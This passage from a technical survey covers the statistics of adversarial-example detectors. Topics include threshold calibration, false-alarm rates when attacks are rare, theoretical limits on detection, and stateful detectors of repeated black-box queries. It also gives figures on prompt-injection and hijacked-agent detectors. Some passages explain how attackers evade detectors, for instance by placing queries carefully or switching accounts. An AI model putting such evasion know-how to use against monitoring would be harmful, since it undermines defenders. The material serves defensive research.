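or about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets therefore produce a detector with a rate above 1%, and about 7% produce one with a rate above 1.5%. With 1,600 clean inputs, the second figure is still about 3%. As the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the exact Beta distribution requires independent data, while exchangeability is enough for the average.

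The relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so it depends on how many clean scores lie beyond the threshold. With 999 clean inputs and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest clean score, and the standard deviation is as large as the target. Matching the relative precision of the 1% example would take 9,999 clean inputs.

A cautious defender can choose a higher threshold. With the 995th smallest score, the chance that the true false-positive rate is at most 1% rises to about 97%, but the average false-positive rate falls to 0.5% and the detector catches somewhat fewer adversarial examples. Bates and colleagues derive a correction that holds for all thresholds at once, so the defender can choose a threshold after seeing the results. With 1,000 clean scores and 90% confidence, the correction raises a $p$ of 0.025 to about 0.038.

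When the calibration set is small, the actual false-positive rate can miss its target. SAEgis, the sparse-autoencoder detector, uses 100 clean images to set a threshold for a 2% target. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* says this ensures that at most 2% of clean samples trigger a false alarm. However, if the threshold is the 98th smallest of the 100 scores, the false-positive rate on new clean images averages 3/101, or about 3%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across calibration sets. Small test sets also give poor estimates of the rate. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% has a 37% chance of flagging none of 100 clean test images.

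### Several thresholds at once

The calculation changes when a detector applies several thresholds to the same input. In the log-odds test, an image from CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes, each with its own threshold, and exceeding any one of them triggers a flag. If 1% of clean images exceed each threshold, the total false-positive rate can be as low as 1%, when the same images exceed all nine, or as high as 9%, when no image exceeds more than one. If the nine comparisons were independent, it would be

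$$1 - 0.99^9 \approx 8.6\%.$$

ImageNet has 999 rival classes for each prediction, so independent comparisons with a 1% false-positive rate each would flag practically every clean image. The real comparisons are not independent, because the scores for all rivals use the same noisy copies and the same predicted class. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues measured false-positive rates far below the 8.6% expected from nine independent comparisons, which suggests that their 1% target applied to the whole test and not to each pair of classes.

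Dividing the permitted error among the rivals is safe but wasteful. Each threshold would get about 0.11%, and even one clean score beyond it would require at least 899 clean images for each predicted class. Calibrating the maximum is more efficient. The defender first fixes the thresholds $\tau_{y,z}$ on other data, then computes

$$M(x) = \max_{z \ne y}\{\bar g_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\}$$

for 999 fresh clean images and flags a new image if its $M$ exceeds the 990th smallest value. The average false-positive rate is then at most 1%, however strongly the comparisons overlap. The individual thresholds now only determine how the false positives are divided among the rivals, so the defender can use adversarial examples to choose them without affecting the guarantee.

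The false-positive guarantee covers clean images as a whole, so the rate for one class can be much higher. If a tenth of the clean images are cats, a detector could flag 10% of the cats and no other clean images, and still meet a 1% target. Calibrating each predicted class separately prevents this, but takes about ten times as much clean data.

### The permutation test for batches

Testing a whole batch by combining the $p$ values of its inputs, as Fisher's method does by adding their logarithms, can raise too many false alarms. The inputs share one calibration set, and an unlucky set shifts all their $p$ values in the same direction. Bates and colleagues calculate that, in large samples with three times as many incoming inputs as calibration scores, a Fisher test with a nominal error of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

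The permutation test, which USAD and other batch detectors use, instead compares the observed statistic $T$ with its values $T_1, \dots, T_R$ after $R$ random splits of the pooled inputs. It raises an alarm when

$$\frac{1 + \#\{r : T_r \ge T\}}{R+1} \le \alpha .$$

With 99 random splits and a target false-positive rate $\alpha$ of 5%, the test flags a batch when no more than four splits give a value at least as high as the observed one. If the batch is clean and comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the labels "reference" and "incoming" are arbitrary, so the observed statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values. Zhou and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate is therefore at most $\alpha$ for any number of splits, though more splits make the result less dependent on chance. The guarantee requires the defender to use separate clean data to estimate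 the weights that combine USAD's two statistics.

The guarantee applies to one test of one batch. At a 5% false-positive rate, a service that tests clean traffic in batches of 50 can expect about one false alarm per 1,000 queries, and each alarm puts 50 harmless queries under suspicion. Testing a sliding window that moves forward one query at a time would detect an attack sooner, but it would require 50 times as many tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm during a day would be much higher than 5%. If the service reuses one reference set, and that set is unrepresentative, it can cause false alarms in batch after batch.

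### When clean data change

None of these guarantees holds if the clean data changes after calibration. Even the mild shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 raised the false-alarm rates of USAD's two statistics above their 5% target. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) reports a much larger increase in collaborative inference, where a small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server that runs the rest. The attacker in this study alters the features in transit. The initial detector was an autoencoder trained on harmless features. It scored each input by how badly the autoencoder reconstructed it and how far its compressed representation had shifted.

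They then added communication noise, in the form of occasional large spikes in the transmitted numbers:

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| Detection rate | 94.5% | 95.8% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 99.6% | 77.8% |

The detector still caught the attacks, but it also flagged nearly a third of the harmless inputs. In a separate test, this type of noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points when moderate and 0.57 when severe, while extreme noise lowered it by 8.29 points. An operator who monitored only accuracy could therefore miss a change that made the detector almost unusable.

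Reconstruction error is sensitive to spikes because it adds up squared differences. If 1,000 numbers are each off by 0.1, their squared differences total 10, and a single spike of 5 adds another 25. Yousefi and Debroy therefore added the median reconstruction error across the numbers and the median distance from that median, both of which a few spikes barely affect. They then trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, on all four measurements from harmless inputs that included noise.

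Under moderate noise, with features from a late layer of the VGG19 network, the new detector, which accounted for noise, had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.86 across attack strengths, compared with 0.35 to 0.73 for a version that did not. The new detector's miss rate and false-positive rate still added up to between 24% and 37%. The sum was 34% for the initial detector under noise, although the two experiments may have differed in noise level and attack strength. Under extreme noise, the new detector's AUC fell to between 0.47 and 0.69 because the noise made harmless and adversarial features look alike.

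Operators can also recalibrate regularly on recent traffic. This restores the false-positive rate, but if noise has raised clean scores into the range of adversarial ones, the higher threshold will miss more attacks. Recent traffic may also contain attacks. Suppose ten of 999 supposedly clean inputs are adversarial and have the ten highest scores. If the threshold is the 990th smallest score, it equals the lowest of those ten, so the detector flags almost no clean inputs but misses any attack that scores lower. Yousefi and Debroy assume an initial period without attacks, which an operator may not be able to verify.

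### Rare attacks

Even a perfectly calibrated detector can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, the detection rate is $D$ and the false-positive rate is $F$, the share of alarms that are correct, called the precision, is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The table applies this to 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
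|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 99.97% | 0.027% | 100 | 27 | 79% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% barely changes the precision. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. Precision reaches 50% only when the false-positive rate is about as low as the share of inputs that are attacks. Axelsson (1999) made this argument for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

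The last row uses the rates that Wan and Yang report for VoteAlign against 40-step PGD. On the same data, a competing detector caught 95.56% of attacks and raised 89 false alarms per 100,000 clean images, which would give a precision of 52%. VoteAlign's results show that very low false-positive rates are possible on test data, at least against these attacks.

Detectors for language models also lose precision when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. One detector's precision was 89.3% when one in 10 inputs was an attack, but would be 7.0% if one in 1,000 were. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that precision also depends on which harmless inputs a test includes. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of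 those chosen to resemble attacks. When 2% of all cases were attacks, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

Bates and colleagues describe a way to limit the share of flagged inputs that are clean. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $p$ values of $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest $p$ values. On average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the flagged inputs is clean, counting the share as zero when nothing is flagged. This threshold is hard to meet when attacks are rare. Flagging a single attack among 1,000 inputs at $\alpha = 10\%$ requires a $p$ value of at most 0.0001, so the attack would have to score higher than at least 9,999 clean inputs.

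### What follows an alarm

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. If the system rejects every flagged input, the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it turns away. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) calculates the effect on accuracy for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, using FGSM attacks with a budget of 8/255. The accuracies are for the classifier and detector together.

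| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 95.4% | 84.6% | 97.3% |

With one attack in 1,000 inputs, overall accuracy is highest at the 1% setting, even though that setting misses over 40% of attacks. With equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, accuracy is highest at 10%. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but they are seldom equally serious. At one attack in 1,000, moving from the 1% to the 5% setting adds about 137 false alarms for each extra attack caught, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 137 times as much harm as a false alarm. For the move from 5% to 10%, the ratio is about 580.

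Rejecting an input does less harm when there is another way to serve the user. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* assumes that the service already has a fallback for refused inputs, and lists access control and automated driving among its uses. A door with face recognition can also have a badge reader, but a car has fewer options when its camera input is refused, especially if the detector rejects a large share of clean images.

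A second check can remove many false alarms before they reach the user. If the first check detects 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs, and the second confirms 95% of the detected attacks and 2% of the false alarms, together they detect 85.5% of attacks and flag 0.1% of clean inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, precision rises from 1.8% to 46%. The second check can also be slow, because it runs only on flagged inputs. A test with 256 noise draws would add about 13 passes through the network per input on average, instead of 256. However, a clean input that triggers one check often triggers another, so the second check may remove fewer false alarms than its false-positive rate on ordinary clean inputs suggests. VoteAlign requires a support vector machine to confirm each alarm, but both of its checks use the same features.

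Human reviewers can judge whether the label fits the picture even when they cannot see the perturbation, but their time is the main constraint. For a service that receives a million images a day, 1,000 of them adversarial, the detector with 90% detection and 5% false positives would raise about 51,000 alarms. Reviewing them at one minute each would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days, while three people would be enough at VoteAlign's rates. Too many false alarms can also lead people to ignore or disable the detector, according to the University of Texas lecture *Intrusion Detection*.

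An operator can respond to different alarms in different ways. Zhou and colleagues suggest slowing down a suspicious source, turning on more resource-intensive defences or sending its traffic to a person. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers policies that set a waiting time before the operator acts on a signal, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

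Operators can also restrict checks to decisions where an attack would do the most harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that this can raise the share of attacks among the checked inputs, and that more false alarms may be justified for a call to confirm a large bank transfer than for blocking routine calls. Suppose 10% of requests contain 90% of the attacks. Checking only those requests raises the share of attacks among checked inputs from 0.1% to 0.9%. For a detector with 99% detection and 1% false positives, this raises precision from 9% to 47%, but the other 10% of attacks go unchecked.

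## What is the best detection rate possible at a given false-positive rate?

Calibration controls the false-positive rate of any score, even a useless one. The share of attacks a detector can catch at that rate depends on how much adversarial inputs differ from clean ones. A defender who knows both distributions can calculate the exact limit. An attacker who tailors each change to the input can make that limit much lower.

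### Two known distributions

Suppose clean inputs follow a distribution $P$ with density $p$, and inputs from one fixed attack follow a distribution $Q$ with density $q$. A detector that flags every input in some region $A$ has false-positive rate $F = P(A)$ and detection rate $D = Q(A)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), $D$ is highest for a given $F$ when $A$ consists of the inputs whose likelihood ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, as *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) notes.

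The proof is short. Let $A^*$ be the region where $q(x) > t\,p(x)$, and let $A$ be any other region with $P(A) \le P(A^*)$. The difference $q - tp$ is positive everywhere in $A^*$ and zero or negative everywhere else, so no region has a larger integral of $q - tp$ than $A^*$. Therefore

$$Q(A^*) - Q(A) \;\ge\; t\,[P(A^*) - P(A)] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

In an invented example, inputs come in three kinds:

| Kind of input | Share of clean inputs | Share of adversarial inputs | Likelihood ratio |
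|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Unusual | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Very unusual | 1% | 40% | 40 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best detector flags only the very unusual inputs and catches 40% of attacks. At 10%, it also flags the unusual inputs and catches 70%. The first percentage point of false positives adds 40 points of detection, and the next nine add only 30. In general, each additional point of false positives adds no more detection than the one before, because the lowest possible miss rate is a convex function of the false-positive rate, as *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows.

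The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same region:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx .$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Since $D - F$ is the difference for one particular region, it cannot exceed the largest difference, so

$$D \le F + \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

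Equivalently, the false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least $1 - \text{TV}$. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a likelihood-ratio test can always reach this minimum by flagging the inputs that are more probable under $Q$ than under $P$. But the test reaches it only at one false-positive rate or over a range of them. In the example, TV is 0.6, and the detector reaches the ceiling of 70% at 10% false positives. At 1% false positives, the ceiling is 61%, well above the best detector's 40%.

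Measured rates can also give a lower bound on the TV distance. For example, the feature-squeezing results of Xu and colleagues on MNIST imply a distance of at least about 0.94 for successful attacks, ignoring sampling error. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, explains the limits of this inference for detectors of AI-written text. A classifier with accuracy $a$ on equal numbers of human-written and AI-written texts shows that the distance is at least $2a - 1$, but low accuracy doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might exist.

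### What a feature extractor can add

A feature extractor cannot increase the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. Under $P$, the probability that the features fall in a given region equals the probability of the set of inputs that map to that region, and the same holds under $Q$. Every test on the features is therefore also a test on the inputs, so the best test on the inputs must be at least as good. The same limit applies to random processing, so adding noise to the detector doesn't create information either.

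An extractor can also lose information without changing the distance. Suppose it gives unusual and very unusual inputs the same features. TV is still 0.6, but a detector limited to 1% false positives can now flag only a random tenth of the merged group, so it catches 7% of attacks instead of 40%. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) states a theorem, known as Blackwell ordering, that covers the whole trade-off. One pair of distributions allows at least as high a detection rate as another at every false-positive rate exactly when some processing, possibly random, turns the first pair into the second. Extracting features is such processing, so it cannot raise the best detection rate at any false-positive rate.

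Features are still useful because we don't know $p$ and $q$ for images with thousands of pixel values, so we can't compute the best test. In feature space, a simple rule may come close to it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) formalizes the practical limit with a computational version of TV, which counts only tests that run in polynomial time. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator can be almost perfectly distinguishable from true randomness in principle, but no fast test can tell them apart without the generator's seed. A good feature extractor can raise the detection rate a defender achieves with limited data and computing power, but it can't raise the maximum rate set by $p$ and $q$.

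A detector that tolerates noise in the features faces a lower ceiling. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, studied detectors whose decision stays the same with probability at least $1 - \lambda$ when Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ disturbs the features. They proved that

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(\psi - \frac{\psi^2}{2}\right) + \frac{1 + 2\lambda - 2\lambda^2}{2(1-\lambda)}, \qquad \psi = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

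Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance between the features of the two groups when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. If each clean image has one adversarial version, $W$ is at most the average distance the attack moves the features. With $\lambda = 1\%$, the AUC can be at most 0.83 if $W$ equals $\sigma$, and at most 0.97 if $W$ equals $2\sigma$. In experiments with deepfake detectors, the AUC fell as tolerance to noise rose. A detector that ignores random changes in the features therefore has difficulty detecting an attack that moves them a similar distance.

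### The AUC bound and a Gaussian example

Averaging the ceiling on the detection rate over all false-positive rates gives a bound on the AUC, which *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* derives for any two distributions:

$$\text{AUC} \le \int_0^1 \min(F + \text{TV},\, 1)\, dF = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2} .$$

An AUC of 0.9 therefore requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate requires a higher TV, at least 0.89, where the AUC bound is 0.994. Some distributions reach the AUC bound exactly. In the paper's construction, a fraction of the adversarial examples equal to the TV falls where clean inputs never occur, so the detector can catch that fraction with no false positives.

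Normal distributions overlap everywhere, so they behave differently. Suppose a score has mean 0 for clean inputs and mean 2 for adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The likelihood ratio is $e^{2s-2}$, which increases with the score $s$, so the best test is a simple threshold. With $\Phi$ again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, the detection rate is

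$$D = \Phi\bigl(2 - \Phi^{-1}(1-F)\bigr).$$

| False-positive rate | Threshold | Best detection rate | Ceiling $F + \text{TV}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 1.00 | 84% | 84% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 73% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 68% |

The total variation distance here is 0.68. The AUC is 0.92, but even the best possible detector misses 86% of attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate. To catch 90% of attacks, the means would have to be 2.9 standard deviations apart at a 5% false-positive rate, 3.6 at 1% and 4.4 at 0.1%.

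The same formula works for multiple features. If the features are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$ and the attack always adds the same known shift $\delta$, the 2 in the formula becomes $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$, the Mahalanobis length of the shift. In the earlier example with two correlated features, a shift of $(1,-1)$ has a Mahalanobis length of 4.5, and the best test detects it 98% of the time at 1% false positives. The larger shift $(2,2)$ has a length of only 2.1, and the best test detects it 39% of the time at the same false-positive rate.

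Testing inputs in batches also raises the best detection rate, because $m$ independent inputs with the same shift multiply that length by $\sqrt{m}$. In the example with a shift of 2, testing four adversarial inputs together raises the best detection rate at 0.1% false positives from 14% to 82%. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* proves more generally that the total variation distance between the two distributions of batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. This requires independent samples all from the same source, and an attacker who needs only one success doesn't have to supply them.

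### More than one clean distribution

Clean inputs rarely come from a single known population. Garland analyses this problem for universities that check essays for AI-written text, where each student writes differently. The results use only the inequality $D \le F + \text{TV}$, so they also apply to a detector that serves many cameras or kinds of image.

If 10% of the clean sources lie within a distance of 0.05 of the adversarial distribution, a detector that catches 80% of attacks must flag at least 75% of the inputs from those sources, which makes the overall false-positive rate at least 7.5%. If the operator instead caps the false-positive rate at 1% for every source, the cap on these nearby sources limits detection to 6% of attacks. A defender who can tell which source an input came from may avoid this compromise by using a separate test for each source.

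There may also be many adversarial distributions. The detection rate that a detector can guarantee against all of them is limited by the one closest to clean data, which an informed attacker will look for.

### Choosing the change after seeing the sample

So far, the attack's distribution has been fixed. Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024), in *Can We Spot a Fake?*, let the attacker see each sample before choosing how to change it. The clean sample $X$ consists of $n$ independent standard normal numbers. The attacker picks a vector $t$ from a set of allowed changes $\mathcal{T}$ and submits $X + rt$, where $r$ sets the scale. The detector knows $\mathcal{T}$ and $r$ and accepts the inputs in a region $A$. It succeeds if

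$$\Pr[X \in A] \ge 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\text{some } t \in \mathcal{T} \text{ gives } X + rt \in A] \le 0.1 .$$

The false-positive rate is then at most 10%, and so is the miss rate, even against an attacker who knows $A$. The detectability radius $r(\mathcal{T})$ is the largest scale at which no region achieves this.

Mendelson and colleagues estimate the radius with the scaled Gaussian width:

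$$\bar w(\mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left\langle X, \frac{t}{\|t\|_2^2} \right\rangle .$$

The inner product is large when some allowed change lines up well with the random sample, so a varied set of changes has a large width. Dividing by the squared length gives more weight to short changes, which are easier to hide. For any set, the radius is at most about $2\bar w(\mathcal{T})$. When $r$ is above this bound, the detector can use a proximity test, which flags an input if it is at least as close to one of the points $rt$ as to the origin.

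For "highly symmetric" sets, the radius is also at least about $2\bar w(\mathcal{T})$. A set is highly symmetric if, for every change it contains, it also contains all changes to the same coordinates that are at least as long.

The simplest example is the set of all vectors of length at least 1, which means the attacker must add a vector of length at least $r$. The best-aligned change points in the direction of $X$ itself, so the width is the average length of $X$, about $\sqrt{n}$, and the radius is about $2\sqrt{n}$. The attacker replaces $X$ with $-X$, a change of length $2\|X\|_2$. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, $-X$ has exactly the same distribution as $X$. The total variation distance is therefore zero, and no test can work, even if the defender knows the strategy. If $r$ is clearly larger than $2\sqrt{n}$, the attacker has to overshoot $-X$, and the resulting vector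 is suspiciously long.

With 3,072 numbers, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the radius is about 111. The transition is sharp. If the minimum length is 105, the theorem limits detection to about 2.4% at 1% false positives, while at 113.4 a check of the vector's length catches about 90%. Detection is much easier when the attacker has to commit in advance. These are approximate lengths at which a detector can catch 90% of attacks at 1% false positives:

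| Attacker's choice | Length of the change |
|---|---|
| One direction, known to the defender | 3.6 |
| A direction unknown to the defender, chosen before seeing the sample | 17 |
| Any direction, chosen after seeing the sample | 113.4 |

The last two figures are for a detector that checks only the length of the submitted vector.

If the attacker may alter at most $s$ of the $n$ numbers, the radius falls to the order of $\sqrt{s \ln(en/s)}$. The attacker's best strategy is then to flip the signs of the $s$ largest numbers, and the matching test checks whether the sum of their squares is abnormally large.

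### How much of the sample must the attacker leave alone?

Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, studied an attacker who can move each of the $n$ numbers up or down by exactly $a$, or leave it alone. The more numbers the attacker leaves alone, the harder the attack is to detect. For large $n$, the threshold for the unchanged share is

$$G(a) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(b - \frac{b^{9}}{3} + \frac{b^{25}}{5} - \cdots\right), \qquad b = e^{-\pi^2/(2a^2)}.$$

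If the share of numbers the attacker leaves unchanged is below $G$ by any fixed margin, a reliable test exists. If that share is slightly above $G$, no test does much better than guessing. For $a = 1$, $G$ is 0.9%, so an attacker can move about 99% of the numbers by one standard deviation without detection. For $a = 2$ the attacker can move about 63% of them, and for $a = 3$ about 27%.

The test divides the number line into intervals of width $a$ and labels them alternately $+1$ and $-1$, with the central interval labelled $+1$. On clean data, the labels average $G(a)$. Moving a number by $a$ reverses its label. If the attacker moved every number, the average would become $-G(a)$, and leaving a share $s$ unmoved can raise it by at most $2s$. Restoring the clean average therefore requires $s$ to be at least $G(a)$. To show that this share is also enough, Smirnov constructed random moves for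 each number, with probabilities chosen so that the results are again independent and normally distributed.

An attacker who sees the data and must move every number in the vector by $a$ can still hide if $a$ is below a critical size, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ as the number of entries $n$ grows. If the attacker chooses the moves before seeing the data, a test of the vector's Euclidean length works for any $a$ that shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$, so it can detect much smaller changes.

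Smirnov also considered changes of one exact length $R$. As long as $X$ is at least $R/2$ long, the attacker can rotate $X$ to a random point at distance $R$ without changing its length, which again preserves the normal distribution. A change much shorter than $2\sqrt{n}$ is therefore practically undetectable in this model. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of about 7, far below $2\sqrt{n}$, which is 111.

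### The focused-width conjecture

The scaled Gaussian width can greatly overestimate the radius for less symmetric sets. Mendelson and colleagues give the example of all vectors of length 1 whose first coordinate is $1/2$ or $-1/2$. The scaled width is of order $\sqrt{n}$, but at $r = 100$ every attack moves the first coordinate by 50 standard deviations, so a detector can check that coordinate alone. They therefore proposed a "focused" width, which considers only a set of directions sufficient to reveal every allowed change. It never exceeds the scaled width, and they conjectured that it matches the detectability radius up to a constant factor for every set that contains $-t$ whenever it contains $t$.

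In July 2026, Gao Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, disproved the conjecture. One counterexample is Smirnov's attacker who has to move every number by the same amount $r$, up or down. The focused width is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ for every $n$, but the detectability radius shrinks towards zero at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. The proof uses the statistic

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi x_j}{r}\right),$$

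which tends to be positive on clean data. Moving every number by $r$ reverses its sign. The focused width is based on linear measurements of the sample, so it cannot account for a periodic test like this one.

In the Gaussian case, the gap appears only when $n$ is very large. Huang's upper bound on the radius falls below 0.80 only when $n$ exceeds about 25 million. For independent numbers from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the gap grows at least as fast as $n^{1/4}$. With 3,072 numbers, the focused width is 0.71, while the radius is at most 0.45. The result for highly symmetric sets still holds, but sets in general no longer have a candidate formula.

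### Why these thresholds do not transfer to images

The results on attackers who see the sample first depend mainly on the assumption that the data is Gaussian with independent coordinates. In natural images, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and there are edges and textures that no Gaussian distribution reproduces. Flipping every value around its mean turns a photograph into something like a negative, which is easy to recognise. Rescaling and rotating the data can remove the correlations but doesn't make the distribution Gaussian.

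Mendelson and colleagues extend part of their theory to other data. Detection above a certain scale remains possible for any distribution, but the guarantee is much weaker. Keeping both error rates below 10% requires a scale about 20 times the corresponding width. The proof that attackers can hide below the threshold still requires independent, symmetric and bounded coordinates. The theorems therefore don't establish that small attacks on real images are undetectable.

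The attacker's goal also differs. In these models, the attacker must make a change of a fixed or minimum size and wins by going unnoticed. An image attacker must keep the change within a maximum size and also make the classifier assign a different label. The label requirement rules out many changes that would be easy to hide, which could make detection easier. The models also assume that the defender knows the clean distribution exactly.

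Applying the theory to features instead of pixels doesn't remove these problems. Lee and colleagues found that normal distributions describe the bulk of each class's features fairly well, but an attacker can reach only the features that a small change to the image can produce. How freely the attacker can move in feature space depends on the network.

The inequality $D \le F + \text{TV}$ has none of these restrictions. It holds for images, features and batches, and limits on detectors that compare stored queries also rely on it. But nobody knows how small an informed attacker can make the total variation distance while still changing the label. Another approach avoids distributions by converting detectors into robust classifiers.

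## How do feature distortion, noise scale and input dimension limit the detection of repeated queries?

A stateful detector compares each new query with stored ones, so it needs to distinguish the distribution of distances between an attacker's queries from the distribution of distances between unrelated clean images. The limit set by total variation distance still applies, but the defender can influence these distances through the choice of feature extractor, and the attacker can influence them by choosing how far apart to place the queries.

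### Why attackers send near-copies

An attacker who cannot see inside a network has to estimate gradients from its outputs. In the NES attack, the attacker adds Gaussian noise $\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \beta^2 I)$ to the current image, queries the noisy copies and combines the noise vectors, giving more weight to those that raised the loss most. The attacker chooses the scale $\beta$ of this query noise, which is separate from the detector noise $\sigma$.

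One round of this gives a poor estimate. If the loss is linear near the image, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients after $k$ noise vectors is about $\sqrt{k/(k+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, 50 noise vectors give a cosine of only 0.13. The attacker therefore takes a small step, estimates again and continues, often for thousands of queries. Another attack, HSJA, uses only labels and alternates gradient estimates with searches for the decision boundary. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) found that HSJA uses 96% of its queries for gradient estimation.

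Chen and colleagues built the first stateful detector around this habit. They trained an encoder to give an image and its slightly altered copies similar features, and different images dissimilar ones. Pixel distance is easier to compute, but a small rotation or shift changes it greatly, and the defender would have to store every image in full. The detector averages the distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours among the same account's earlier queries. Because it needs 50 neighbours and clears its store after each alarm, it can flag at most about one attack query in 51. An attacker with many accounts can continue after an alarm by switching to another account.

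### Matching by hashes

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed a detector that could check one store shared by all accounts. Comparing an ImageNet picture with a million stored pictures pixel by pixel took them 23 minutes. Blacklight replaces this with a search for identical hashes, which are short codes computed from parts of the image:

1. It rounds pixel values, from 0 to 255, into bins 50 levels wide, so that most small changes disappear.
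2. It writes the image as one long row of numbers and takes every run of 20 consecutive numbers, called a window. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 windows.
3. It computes a hash of each window, using a secret random value so that an attacker cannot predict the result.
4. It keeps the 50 numerically highest hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags the image if more than 25 of them match any one stored fingerprint.

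Keeping the highest hashes, rather than a random selection from each image, means that two similar images mostly keep the same windows. The windows are 50 numbers long for ImageNet and also for MNIST, where large black backgrounds would otherwise give unrelated digits too many windows in common.

Li and colleagues bounded the probability that two images match. If $c$ of the $N$ windows differ between them, then

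$$\Pr[\text{match}] \le \sum_{j=26}^{50} \frac{\binom{N-c}{j}\binom{c}{50-j}}{\binom{N}{50}} .$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, this bound is about 0.1% when 30% of the windows are the same, 44% when half are, and 99.8% when 70% are. The measured probabilities were close to the bound.

A little noise can change the hashes of half the windows, because a window's hash changes if even one of its 20 numbers moves to another bin. Half the windows keep their hashes if each number has a 3.4% chance of moving. If pixel values are spread evenly within the bins, that chance corresponds to a noise scale of about two brightness levels, or 0.008 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For windows of 50 numbers, the noise scale that changes half the hashes is about 0.003. This estimate depends on the length of the windows and not on the size of the image.

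*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses a perceptual hash, which is meant to change little between images that look alike. It smooths the image slightly and keeps only the hue. It then adds up the hue in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours. The detector compares two images by counting the differences between their records.

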